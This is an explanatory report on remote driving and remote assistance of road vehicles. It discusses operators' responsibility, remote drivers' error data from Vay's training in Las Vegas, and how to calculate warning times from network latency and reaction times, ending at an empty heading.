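# Shared responsibility between humans and automated alerts in remote operation of vehicles

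## What remote operation is and what the alerts are for

Remote operation means a person outside a road vehicle drives it, helps it or watches over it through a wireless link. Companies use it to deliver rental cars with nobody inside, to help robotaxis through situations their software cannot resolve, and to move stuck vehicles out of the way. The remote operator sits at a desk, sometimes in another state or country, and sees the road through the vehicle's cameras. Software can analyse the same sensor data and raise an alert, an automatic signal that draws the operator's attention to a hazard, a fault or a request. For example, an alert may indicate that the vehicle is drifting out of its lane, that a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, or that a robotaxi has stopped and needs an answer. Alerts are useful because a remote operator sees less of the road than someone in the driver's seat,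 and sees it after a delay. They also split the job of noticing danger between a person and a machine, so after a crash it may be unclear which should have caught the problem.

### Driving, assisting and monitoring

In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes. The German company Vay has offered a commercial remote-driving service in Las Vegas since January 2024, according to DW's *German firm starts remote-driving car service in Las Vegas* (2024). Vay's *Welcome to the future* explains that a customer orders an electric rental car in an app, a remote driver delivers it with no one inside, and the customer gets in and drives it like any other car. The remote driver's station has a steering wheel, pedals, sound from the car, and six screens that together show the view all around the car, according to the investor-research site Sacra. Vay planned to expand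 its fleet from 100 cars to 175 during 2026, according to 105.7 Maxima's *Vay Grows Remote-Driving Rental Fleet to 175 Cars in Las Vegas* (2026).

In remote assistance, an automated driving system controls the vehicle's motion throughout, and a person answers its queries or gives it advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the robotaxi company's assistants do not watch any car continuously. They respond when a car sends a request, and the driving system can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, which is too few to watch them all.

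US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about this work in February 2026, and most of them described it in similar terms. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, cannot drive its trucks remotely, and that a truck must stay safe even if nobody answers its request. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant answers. Tesla, the exception among the seven, said its assistants may take direct control as a last resort, starting at 2 mph or less and never exceeding 10 mph, so the same employee can serve as both assistant and remote driver.

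Remote monitoring means watching a vehicle's data with little or no power over its motion. The closest example in the companies' letters is from Zoox, another robotaxi company, which told Markey that its operators monitor the fleet but don't get involved until a car sends a request. Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, count monitoring as a kind of remote operation, in which a monitor might, for example, trigger an emergency stop. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, disagree, arguing that people monitor well only when they know what they have to detect, which makes monitoring a part of driving or assisting. That classification is sensible, but someone in a control room with a dozen vehicles on the screen and a stop button still has a distinct job, and depends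 on alerts more than a remote driver does.

Shi and colleagues distinguish remote driving from remote assistance by where the operator's input enters the driving software. The software senses the surroundings, plans a path, and then acts through the steering, throttle and brakes. An operator is assisting if their input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the acting stage. This test works better than looking for a steering wheel, because an operator can assist with a wheel or drive with a mouse. Suppose a car has stopped for a dark patch on the road that might be a shadow. If the operator turns a wheel to show how they would pass it, and the software treats the movement as a hint about what the patch is, the operator is assisting. In one method that Majstorović and colleagues survey, the operator sends a path together with speeds and the vehicle follows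 it strictly, which they class as remote driving. If the operator only clicks points on a map and the vehicle plans its own way along them, they class it as assistance.

### Once round the loop

When a pedestrian steps out in front of a remotely driven car, a camera records the movement. An encoder in the car compresses the video, because the raw data would overwhelm the mobile network. The network carries the compressed video to the control room, where a computer decodes and displays it. The remote driver sees the pedestrian, decides to brake and presses a pedal. The driver's station encodes the pedal's position and sends it to the car. Both the pedestrian and the car have moved by the time the car decodes the command and brakes.

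*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the seven companies' answers, includes figures for the delays. Motional, a robotaxi company, reported 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator and 80 milliseconds back. A car at 50 km/h travels about five metres during that round trip, not counting the operator's reaction time. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reported 100 to 140 milliseconds one way, with a worst case of 500. These figures are for remote assistance, where the vehicle does its own emergency braking and a late answer mostly causes delay. For remote driving, the same report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can be dangerous. Losing the connection also matters more in remote driving. *Technical report of the working group “Research Needs in Teleoperation”*, by Baumann, Bengler and colleagues, points out that an automated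 vehicle hardly needs the link, whereas remote driving is impossible without it.

Remote operators lose sensory information as well as time. A driver in the car feels the deceleration and notices at once if the brakes grab or the tyres slide, but an operator at a desk feels none of this unless the station is built to imitate it. Ordinary screens show both eyes the same picture, and moving the head does not shift near objects against far ones, so the operator has to judge a gap from size, position and movement. The cameras and screens also limit side vision, where a driver in the car might catch a cyclist coming up alongside. Six screens help, but the operator still has to look at the right one. Majstorović and colleagues name delay and reduced awareness of the surroundings as the two main difficulties of direct remote control, and they list attempts to ease them, including headsets and displays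 that predict where the vehicle and other road users will be.

Alerts could make up for some of these losses. The vehicle may carry sensors that measure distance directly, and it can detect wheel slip or an object beside the rear door, all of which the operator may miss on a screen. Software in the control room that analyses the incoming video can't detect anything until the first half of the delay has passed, whereas software in the vehicle can send a short message without waiting for the video. Waymo's reply gives about 100 milliseconds as the design target for a collision alert to reach an operator.

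### From information to intervention

Alerts are one level of automated help, and each successive level takes over a little more of the operator's work.

At the lowest level, the system only shows information. It might draw the car's predicted position over the delayed video, or a suggested path that the remote driver can follow or ignore. At the next level, the system uses a tone, a flashing symbol or a vibration to warn the driver that something needs attention now. The driver keeps full control, which is an advantage, but this also means the warning has no effect until the driver has noticed it, understood it and responded, and the response has reached the vehicle.

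At a higher level, the system resists the driver's input. For example, a motor in the steering wheel pushes against a turn towards an occupied lane, or a pedal stiffens. The driver can overcome the resistance if the system is wrong. In a remote station the wheel has no mechanical connection to the tyres, so the designers have to create this force deliberately. If the vehicle's computer calculates the force, it reaches the driver's hands late, like everything else sent from the vehicle.

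At the highest level, the vehicle brakes or steers by itself. This includes automatic emergency braking, familiar from ordinary cars, and shared control, in which software in the vehicle checks each remote command and overrides any that would cause a collision or take the car off the road. Shi and colleagues also describe a gentler safeguard, a speed limit that drops as objects get closer. None of these has to wait for the network, so they can still work when a warning would come too late. But they can also be wrong when nobody is able to stop them in time. The evidence for shared control was thin in 2022, when Majstorović and colleagues reviewed six approaches. They describe only one as having been tested in a user study with human operators and a real vehicle, and most of the others had been run in simulation.

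### Three senses of responsibility

People in this field use "responsible" in at least three senses, and arguments go wrong when people switch between them. The first is the person's task, or what their job requires them to do. The second is causal responsibility, or how much the person's own actions determined the outcome. The third is liability, the legal duty to pay compensation or face punishment.

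The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

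The assistant's task was to answer that question correctly. Waymo does not ask its assistants to watch the street and step in unprompted. The car was standing still until the wrong answer arrived, so the answer very probably contributed to the car passing the bus. But the software also sent the question, accepted the reply and drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus without the assistant's involvement, so something about the scene may have been easy to misread, or drivers there may ignore school buses. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not describe what the assistant could see on the screen. Liability depends instead on whom the law treats as the driver, which varies by statute, so a company could owe the whole penalty for a mistake that was entirely its employee's.

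### Is an assistant doing safety-critical work?

Companies usually answer no, based on standard definitions. SAE International, the engineering body whose terms most of the industry uses, defines remote assistance as providing information or advice to a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. It defines remote driving as performing, in real time, some or all of the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, speed, and detecting and responding to objects. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, went further in a 2023 best-practice document, stating that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions" such as the driving task. Interiano repeats the point for Aurora, saying that the driving system alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely.

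Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that remote assistants do perform part of the driving task when they identify an object or read a traffic light. He would replace the labels "driver" and "assistant" with six roles, including supervisor, decider and incident responder. A supervisor must notice trouble without a prompt. A decider answers questions from the system and owes reasonable care in those answers, but not in everything else the vehicle does. An incident responder deals with the aftermath of a crash or breakdown, which can be dangerous even though no one is driving. In one such case, the NTSB found that a remote assistant called 911 after a Waymo car struck a student, and later directed the car to the kerb.

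Koopman's best argument, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, is a thought experiment. A trolley driver misreads a red light, accelerates and causes a crash. The driver is plainly responsible. The example then changes in steps. The driver moves to a remote centre and uses "stop" and "go" buttons instead of pedals. Software takes over most of the stopping and starting, and connects the person only when it has low confidence in its reading of a light. The button press then goes through a machine-learning system that has learned to move the trolley whenever someone presses "go". Finally, only the job title changes, from operator to assistant. Koopman sees no point in this sequence at which the person stops being responsible for pressing "go" at a red light.

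Koopman is right about the button, but it is less clear whether the person is still a driver. One of the steps changes the job, because once the software requests help only when its confidence is low, nobody expects the operator to watch the rest of the trip. Koopman's own category of "decider" fits that person better than "driver".

The companies reply that the vehicle checks the advice. Waymo's letter cites a case in which a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The newsletter Changing Lanes presents remote assistance as nothing scandalous, comparing it to a taxi driver radioing dispatch in an ambiguous situation. The comparison works well for a closed road but badly for a traffic light, because taxi drivers judge the colour themselves. A vehicle can check a suggested path against its own sensors, but it has much less information for checking a person's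 answer about something its own software found ambiguous. The check did not stop the car in Austin. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an earlier case, in January 2024, in which a Waymo car ran a red light after a wrong command from a remote operator and a moped rider fell, apparently while reacting to the car.

Waymo also says that its cars often request context even when they could proceed confidently. Koopman replies that a request is pointless if the response cannot change what the car does. This slightly overstates the case, since a second opinion can be worth having even if it rarely changes anything. But when it does change what the car does, the person who gave it has affected safety.

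Even researchers who keep the label "assistant" accept that some of this work is safety-critical. Shi and colleagues consider an assistant who tells a vehicle it can drive through an area where its sensors have detected an object. The vehicle may then disregard the object, and its collision avoidance may no longer be reliable. They write that the assistant has to keep watching in that situation.

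## Finding the driving errors that alerts should catch

A list of alerts should start from the errors that remote drivers make. Probably the most detailed public record of these comes from Vay's training drives in Las Vegas, where a safety driver sat in the car and took control when the trainee made an error. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) sorts 183 of these takeovers by cause. For each kind of error, someone designing alerts can ask what the driver was missing and whether a signal could have supplied it.

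### The Vay training record

Between August 2023 and December 2024, 25 trainees drove 14,291.65 km remotely on public streets. They said aloud what they were about to do and what had changed around the car. The safety driver took over, by pressing a pedal or moving the steering wheel, if a trainee departed from the announced plan, broke a traffic rule or created a possible danger. Hans and Adamy later classified the takeovers from video and kept only those in which the trainee had made the error and the safety driver was right to step in. On average, there was one such takeover every 78 km, or about every three and a half hours of driving.

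The trainees' screens already showed the car's predicted path in blue, with an extra metre of margin on each side, along with the speed, the latency and the forces of braking and cornering. So they made these errors with good information but, as far as the paper describes, no warnings.

The counts below are calculated from Hans and Adamy's percentages. The last column is an inference from the circumstances of each error, and nobody has tested these alerts on Vay's drivers.

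| Error | Takeovers | Usual circumstances | Alert that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor response to other road users or obstacles | 69 (37.7%) | Two-thirds at junctions, 61% below 6 mph | Warning of a conflict before the car moves into the junction |
| Leaving the lane | 41 (22.4%) | 78% to the left, over half in turns below 12 mph | Warning when the predicted path through a turn leaves the lane |
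| Braking late for a sign or signal | 35 (19.1%) | Driver had usually seen it | Cue for when and how hard to brake |
| Light turning red | 14 (7.7%) | 64% above 19 mph | Early indication of whether the car can still stop |
| Other | 24 (13.1%) | Not described | None without a closer look at the videos |

### Late braking and red lights

The late-braking cases are the most informative, because Hans and Adamy checked whether the driver had noticed the stop sign or traffic light. Trainees with less than 200 km of remote driving accounted for 27 of the 35 cases. In 25 of those 27, the trainee recognised the sign or light and called it out but didn't brake well enough. In the other two, the trainee was watching other road users and did not react to the sign or light. More experienced trainees reacted in all eight of their cases but also failed to stop in time.

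A voice announcing "stop sign ahead" would therefore have told nearly all of these drivers something they had just said themselves. They needed help judging when to start braking. But talking through the drive probably made the trainees look harder for signs. A remote driver working in silence may miss more of them, so a sign alert might still be useful in ordinary service.

Vay's data on harsh driving could guide the design of the braking help. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, examined 2,644 km driven by 20 remote drivers, partly with nobody in the car. They found 558 cases of a driver braking harder than 2.5 m/s². When drivers braked harshly because they had braked late for a stop sign or red light, the car was going faster than 12 mph when braking began in 89% of cases, and the driver braked sharply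 until the car stopped in 94%. Drivers also braked harder than they needed to, and two-thirds of those cases came just before a junction with a stop sign or traffic lights.

This is a problem for a simple "brake now" alarm. It might get drivers to brake earlier, but it could also make them brake even harder, which is dangerous if another car is close behind. A cue that also shows how much braking the stop requires would be better. Of the 19 Vay drivers who answered a questionnaire, 11 named braking as a challenge, more than named any other manoeuvre. Some of Vay's drivers already use a cue like this. One driver with 1,000 to 1,500 km of experience described lining up a box on the screen with the stop line while braking. An alert could build on this kind of display, for example by sounding when the predicted stopping point moves past the line and the driver has not yet pressed the brake pedal.

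It is less clear why braking is so hard. Hans and Adamy suspect that drivers lack the feel of deceleration, which the station partly replaces with figures and graphics. Schippers, Schrank and colleagues (2025), in *A Motion for No Motion*, tested motion feedback for driving a real vehicle remotely and found it redundant at low speed. That weakens the explanation for slow manoeuvres but leaves it open for a stop from 30 mph.

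Most drivers in the red-light cases also knew about the hazard. In 10 of the 14 cases, the remote driver made the wrong choice, either trying to get through or braking too hard. In the other four, the driver responded too late, too slowly or not at all. Telling drivers that the light has changed doesn't help them much in deciding whether to stop. Software could calculate from speed, distance and latency whether the car can still stop comfortably, and show the driver the answer before the light changes.

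### Lane departures in slow turns

Of the 41 takeovers for leaving the lane, 23 happened while the car was turning left or right at less than 12 mph (19 km/h), so lane drift may be harder to cover than it sounds, even though many cars already have a lane departure warning. Hans and Adamy suggest latency, missing physical feedback or a distorted sense of space as possible reasons. They do not make clear how many trainees had noticed that they were going wide or cutting the corner.

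Ordinary lane warnings may be inactive in these situations. The original text of UNECE's *Regulation No 130* (2014), the UN rule on lane departure warning for buses and heavier goods vehicles, requires the system to work only above 60 km/h, on straight roads and on bends with a radius of at least 250 metres, far gentler than a turn at a street corner. For passenger cars and vans in the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) requires the warning between 65 and 130 km/h on straight roads. Vay's trainees drove on streets with a limit of 35 mph, about 56 km/h, so a system that met only these minimums could have been off throughout every trip.

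These rules don't govern cars in Las Vegas, and a manufacturer anywhere can make its warning work at lower speeds. Anyone planning to rely on a car's built-in system should check the speed at which it switches on and whether it still warns when the driver indicates. Both rules allow the system to suppress the warning when the driver's actions suggest an intention to leave the lane, and drivers normally indicate before they turn.

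A warning for slow turns has to work differently, by comparing the car's predicted path, which Vay's station already draws, with the lane's path through the junction. Lane markings may not be enough to locate the lane, since they often stop at the edge of the junction, so the software may need a detailed map. The direction of the errors is also useful for the design, as 78% of the departures were to the left. Traffic in Las Vegas keeps to the right, so drivers cross the line on their left if they swing wide in a right turn or cut the corner in a left turn. Together, these two mistakes could explain the high share of departures to the left, though Hans and Adamy do not separate them.

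### Other road users

The largest category is also the hardest to turn into an alert, because it covers two errors that call for different warnings. Hans and Adamy define it as failing to react in time to other road users or objects. Their label, "impatient", suggests a driver who saw another car and went anyway, but the definition also includes drivers who never saw it. A driver who has missed a cyclist needs to know that the cyclist is there and on which side, while one who has seen the cyclist but misjudged the gap needs to know that the gap is too small. The published figures don't show how many of the 69 cases were of each kind, though someone with the videos and the trainees' spoken commentary could probably work it out.

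In 43 of the 69 cases, the car was at or near a junction and moving at less than 12 mph. A forward collision warning designed to detect when the car is closing in on the one ahead would be a poor match for many of these cases. To catch them, the system would have to watch crossing traffic from both sides and warn the driver before the car enters the path of that traffic.

Neither paper counts pedestrians separately, so we can't tell from them how often a pedestrian alert would have helped. The main reason for one is how badly a collision would hurt the pedestrian. The remote drivers who answered the questionnaire said they had to anticipate what pedestrians and cyclists would do, and one spoke of looking 15 seconds ahead.

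Hans and Adamy also leave out takeovers in which another road user was at fault. This makes sense in a study of drivers' mistakes, but it removes some of the most useful cases for designing alerts. A remote driver needs a warning when another car runs a red light just as much as when they make a mistake themselves. A company that builds its alert list from takeovers should include these cases.

### How serious the errors were

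Frequency alone is a poor guide to priorities, because a rare error may be the one that kills someone. In their paper on performance challenges, Hans and Adamy rate each takeover by what happened or would probably have happened without it. Their scale has three groups:

- **U1 to U3 and M0** cover events with little or no outward effect. The remote driver may have handled an unusual situation well, or a passenger may have felt uncomfortable.
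- **M1** means that other road users had to react, or would have had to, but without an emergency manoeuvre. It also covers minor violations such as not stopping at a stop sign. **M2** means that others would have had to brake or swerve hard, or that the car would have committed a severe violation such as running a red light.
- **S0 to S3** cover a significant chance of an accident. S0 is minor damage such as a scratched mirror, S1 is significant damage with at most moderate injuries, S2 is serious injury, and S3 is life-threatening injury or death.

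They report 104 takeovers in M1, 22 in M2, and one each in S0 and S1. These total only 128 of the 183, and it is unclear from the text whether the two larger figures cover all the trainees or only the least experienced. Either way, most of the takeovers they describe prevented something that other people on the road could have coped with.

That is reassuring about the trainees, but the scale has a weakness for ranking alerts. A trainee who rolls past a stop sign on an empty street gets an M1, but the same mistake could have been an S2 or S3 if a cyclist had been crossing. The ranking needs to consider an error's worst plausible outcome as well as what was on the road that day. Neither paper breaks severity down by type of error, so a designer would have to go back to the videos to match them.

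### What changes with practice

Takeovers per 100 km fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 km and then levelled off. The largest drop came after the first 200 km, which is only about eleven hours of driving at the novices' average speed. Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, found that the distance covered per minute followed a similar curve, levelling off from about 400 km. Their data come from the same company, city and period, so this is not independent confirmation.

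Some of the improvement may have come from weaker trainees leaving the sample early, which would have raised the average without any learning. All 25 trainees contributed to the figures for the first 200 km, but only 18 to those for 200 to 500 km and 16 to those beyond. Safety drivers may also have given more leeway to trainees they knew. Still, takeovers fell so far that learning is very likely the main reason.

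Some types of error fell more than others with experience. Trainees in their first 200 km left the lane in a slow turn about once every 197 km, and those with more experience did so only once every 5,080 km, though the second figure is very rough because it comes from just two takeovers. Late braking, in cases where the driver had reacted to the sign, went from once every 165 km to once every 1,270 km. Poor responses to other road users went from once every 84 km to once every 508 km, and were the most common error in the table among the more experienced trainees.

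A company could therefore use different alerts at different stages. A turn warning could be useful during training but mostly unnecessary afterward. Conflict warnings at junctions seem worth keeping for everyone, although the errors they are meant to catch are so rare that false alarms are hard to limit. A few more supervised hours might reduce late braking as much as a new alert would.

### Errors missing from the record

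Hans works in Vay's operational safety department, which supported his research, and both papers depend on the company's own data. The trainees drove in daylight, without rain, snow or ice, on streets with limits up to 35 mph, so the data don't cover errors made at night, on wet roads or on motorways. Hans and Adamy also acknowledge that they can't tell whether each error would have led to danger if the safety driver had waited. Comparable figures for driving without a safety driver would help. Fraunhofer's *Without safety, new mobility solutions will fall to the wayside* (2025), a preview of a conference talk on this work, mentions more than two years of such driving but gives no counts of errors or incidents.

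The papers also exclude technical failures such as a lost connection. Many remotely driven vehicles respond to a lost connection by immediately braking to a stop. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated this from about 186,000 starting scenes based on recorded city traffic, and found that the vehicle behind often hit the braking car. They don't claim to estimate how often this would happen on real roads. An alert can't help the remote driver once the connection is lost, but a warning that the signal is weakening might give them time to slow down gently.

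Designers can look for other errors they have missed with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which needs no accident data. The analyst first lists the hazards and draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. For each command, the analyst then asks what would happen if the operator failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon. Finally, the analyst looks for the causes of each unsafe action.

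*Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles* (Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2021) applied the method to remote driving and found 17 unsafe actions for the brake command alone. Some match the Vay record, such as braking too late for an object or a signal. The record does not include others, such as braking too hard or too little in a bend on a slippery road, braking too early with a vehicle behind, and releasing the brake too soon. The method can add items to an alert list, but it doesn't show how common each one is.

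Hoffmann and Diermeyer list 27 possible causes for one of the 17, failing to brake for an object ahead. Many have nothing to do with the driver's skill. Dirt on the lens, fog or darkness may hide the object, video compression may blur it, the network may drop the data, or a reflection may cover that part of the operator's screen. These causes call for a different kind of alert that warns the driver that the picture has become unreliable.

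Faults that mislead the driver can also affect the hazard alerts. If a camera lens is dirty, the detection software may miss the same pedestrian as the driver, so a second sensor such as radar helps. Similarly, if the software that predicts the car's path assumes more grip than the road offers, it may draw a path that clears an obstacle when the car is sliding towards it, and an alert that relies on that path will not sound.

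## Calculating how early a warning must come

A warning helps only if the remote driver can act on it before the car hits something or leaves its lane. To find out how early it has to come, a designer adds up the time each step takes, from detecting the hazard to stopping or steering the car, and compares the total with the time available.

### The steps and the formulas

The calculation starts with the time needed for detection. The software typically waits until it has detected a hazard in several video frames, because alerts based on a single frame would be wrong too often. More time passes while the alert travels to the control room, the driver notices it and brakes or steers, the command travels back, and the vehicle responds. *End-to-End Teleoperated Driving Video Transmission Under 6G with AI and Blockchain* (2026) adds up similar delays for a driver who reacts to the video alone,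 and converts the total into the distance the vehicle covers in that time.

If a collision is possible, the time available is the time to collision:

time to collision = distance to the obstacle ÷ closing speed

The closing speed is the car's speed minus the speed at which the object ahead is moving in the same direction. A pedestrian crossing the road isn't moving along it, so the closing speed is the car's own speed. The formula assumes constant speeds, so a warning based on it comes later than it should when a vehicle ahead is braking.

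For a car drifting out of its lane, the equivalent is the time to line crossing:

time to line crossing = distance from the wheel to the line ÷ sideways speed towards the line

This calculation works when a car drifts steadily on a straight road. In the slow turns where Vay's trainees often left their lane, both the lane and the car's path curve, so the software has to project the path and find when a wheel will first touch the line.

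The driver can stop in time if the time to collision, when the hazard becomes detectable, is at least:

detection + delay in both directions + reaction + speed ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The last term comes from the braking distance, which is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. Dividing that distance by the speed converts it to seconds of time to collision.

### A pedestrian at 35 mph

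Suppose a remotely driven car is travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s). The total delay is 0.3 s, the driver reacts in 1.0 s, and the car brakes at 6 m/s², which is a hard stop on a dry road. The car covers 1.3 × 15.6 = 20.3 m before the brakes act and another 20.3 m while braking. It needs about 41 m to stop, so the alert must come when the time to collision is at least 2.6 s. Detection time and any brake lag add to this, and each extra 0.1 s adds 1.6 m.

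A driver who has only 2.6 s must brake very hard. Stopping at a gentler 2.5 m/s² takes 69 m, which requires 4.4 s of warning.

Now suppose a person steps out 1.5 s ahead of the car, about 23 m away. A warning triggered by that step comes too late for the operator to stop the car in time. The car travels 20 of the 23 metres before it starts to brake, and reaches the person at about 32 mph. The person might jump clear or the operator might swerve, but a design should not rely on either. Automatic braking in the vehicle doesn't depend on the network or the operator, and could just about stop the car in time if it reacted within 0.2 s.

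### A car drifting towards the line

A car whose wheel is 0.5 m from the line and drifting towards it at 0.3 m/s will cross in 1.7 s. The delay and the driver's reaction take 1.3 s, so when the correction arrives, the wheel is 11 cm from the line and the steering has about 0.4 s to take effect. This is probably enough, because a slow drift takes little steering to correct. If the car drifted twice as fast, it would cross after 0.8 s, before the driver's correction arrived.

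The table shows both examples with shorter and longer delays.

| Total delay | Distance needed to stop | Time to collision needed | Time left to steer before the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 37.4 m | 2.4 s | 0.6 s |
| 0.3 s | 40.6 m | 2.6 s | 0.4 s |
| 0.5 s | 43.7 m | 2.8 s | 0.2 s |

Increasing the delay from 0.1 s to 0.5 s adds about 6 m, or 17%, to the stopping distance. In the lane example, the same increase removes more than two-thirds of the time left for steering. Delay therefore matters more for lane warnings than for braking from this speed, at least when the car is already close to the line.

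### Delays on real networks

The assumed 0.3 s delay is realistic for some systems but optimistic for others. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured the total delay on a research car in Luxembourg over commercial mobile networks. They timed how long the car's steering wheel took to start moving after they turned the remote one, and how long a light in front of the car's camera took to appear on the operator's screen. The median total was 516 ms on 4G and 498 ms on 5G.

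The network caused very little of this. It took about 10 ms to carry a command and 15 ms to carry a video frame. Provost and colleagues estimated, by subtracting the delays they could measure, that the camera took about 120 ms and the steering system about 270 ms. A better camera and steering actuator would therefore help this car much more than a faster network. Other vehicles may respond much faster. Prakash, Vignati and colleagues (2022) put their car's response at about 20 ms in gentle driving in *Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation*. Brakes may also respond at a different speed from steering, so a company needs to measure both on its own vehicle.

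Other measurements cover only part of the loop. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026), a study in Modena, reports a delay of 150 to 160 ms from camera to screen in the laboratory, and 5G added another 18 to 20 ms. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) gives about 300 ms from the vehicle to the operator and 100 ms back, close to the figures Motional reported to Senator Markey.

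The Luxembourg average doesn't show the longest delays, and it came from a parked car. For *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) streamed video and other sensor data over public 5G in Minneapolis. The delay of each frame rose by about 48% when the radio signal went from good to poor, and by up to 85% when the connection switched back and forth between cells, which happened while the vehicle was driving in a loop and making turns. Novice remote drivers also tend to leave their lane in turns, so the picture may be most delayed when they need it most. Fezeu and colleagues conclude that one camera stream is feasible most of the time, but that the slowest frames remain a safety concern.

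### Delay in metres

A given delay is more dangerous at higher speed, so German law expresses it as a distance. The transport ministry's regulation on remote driving, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025), took effect in December 2025. It defines *Fahrtverzug* as the distance in metres that the vehicle travels without control by the remote driver because of the transmission delay. This distance is the speed multiplied by the delay, which gives 2.78 m at 50 km/h with a 0.2 s delay, and 4.7 m in the 35 mph example.

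The regulation limits the combined video and command delay to 0.2 s unless the company takes extra measures. Warnings from driver-assistance systems have a separate limit of 0.2 s to reach the station. When the combined delay exceeds 0.2 s, the station must alert the driver and display a lower speed, at which the car travels no further during the delay than it would have in 0.2 s at its original speed. With a delay of 0.25 s, for example, a driver doing 50 km/h has to slow to 40 km/h. If the delay is still too long after the driver slows down, the station calculates a new, lower speed.

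Under this rule, the driver in the pedestrian example would have to slow from 35 mph to about 23 mph. From that speed the car stops in 22.5 m, just short of the person it would otherwise have hit at 32 mph. Most of the reduction in stopping distance comes from shorter reaction and braking distances, and only about 1.6 m comes from the car travelling less far during the delay.

The regulation defines the delay as ending when a command reaches the vehicle's actuators, which excludes the time the steering or brakes take to respond. By this definition, the Luxembourg car's delay would be roughly 0.23 s, but the full loop takes half a second. A designer should use the longer figure in the time budget.

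### How quickly remote drivers react

The 1.0 s reaction time in the examples is harder to replace with a measured value. Hoffmann, Willert and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times*, showed 34 people recorded driving videos and asked them to brake when necessary. In most of the videos, a ball rolled into the road. On average, people braked after about 0.57 s when the picture was clear and 0.94 s when compression badly degraded it. They weren't driving, they kept a foot on the brake, and they knew something might appear. A working remote driver will probably be slower, so 1.0 s is plausible but could be too short.

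Picture quality has a large enough effect to include in the budget. The difference between the best and worst pictures amounts to 5.6 m at 35 mph, which is more than the vehicle travels during the 0.3 s delay. Remote-driving systems compress the video more when the connection weakens, so a driver may get a blurred picture and a long delay together.

*Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024), from Newcastle University, measured how quickly remote drivers responded to requests from a real 40-tonne automated truck. Drivers watching the truck took 2.9 s on average to move a hand or answer aloud, and those reading on a tablet took 8.2 s. The requests were to take over or to approve a manoeuvre, and the truck stopped before it handed over control, so these times don't belong in the braking formula. Even so, a distracted operator can't be relied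 on in an emergency, because a vehicle at 35 mph covers 128 m in 8.2 s.

Neither study measured how long someone already driving remotely takes to respond to an alert, which is the figure a designer needs most. Evidence from in-car driving suggests leaving a generous margin. In *Driver Response Time to Midblock Crossing Pedestrians*, 50 people drove a car simulator in which a pedestrian crossed from the far side of the road. The mean time to impact was 4.35 s, well above the 2.6 s calculated here, and 8% of the drivers still hit the pedestrian.

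An average reaction time is also the wrong value to plan with, because many drivers will be slower. With a reaction time of 1.5 s, the car in the example needs 48 m, or 3.1 s.

### Running the detector in the vehicle

On a good connection, running the detection software in the vehicle instead of the control room saves little time. A detector in the Luxembourg car would still wait about 120 ms for the camera. It would avoid the compression, transmission and decoding, and so might receive each frame 50 ms earlier than one in the control room. At 35 mph the car travels less than a metre in that time, and sending the alert uses up part of the gain.

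The stronger reasons for putting the detector in the vehicle are that it keeps working when frames reach the control room late or not at all, and that it gets the images before compression blurs them. A detector in the control room receives only the video that the driver receives.

The vehicle can also use sensors whose data the network can't carry. Fezeu and colleagues calculate that a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, needs 277 megabits per second, but uploads on the network they mainly studied averaged about 78. Mobile networks mostly serve people who download, and *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) identifies the upload as the bottleneck for running driving software outside the vehicle.

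*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) describes a simulation in which a program at the remote end steered a car along a lane at 30 km/h using only the video it received. The system already had about 62 ms of video delay. The car finished all 30 runs with no added delay, 93% with 75 ms added, half with 150 ms, and 37% with 225 ms.

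Most of the trouble came from the program correcting errors that were already out of date, which made the car swing from side to side. A program that only warns would not fail in this way, but a lane warning based on the same delayed video would still use the car's earlier position.

Software that detects a frozen picture still belongs in the control room, where it can check whether new frames are arriving and alert the driver if they stop. Otherwise, the driver might mistake a still image for an empty road.

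### Why variable delay is harder

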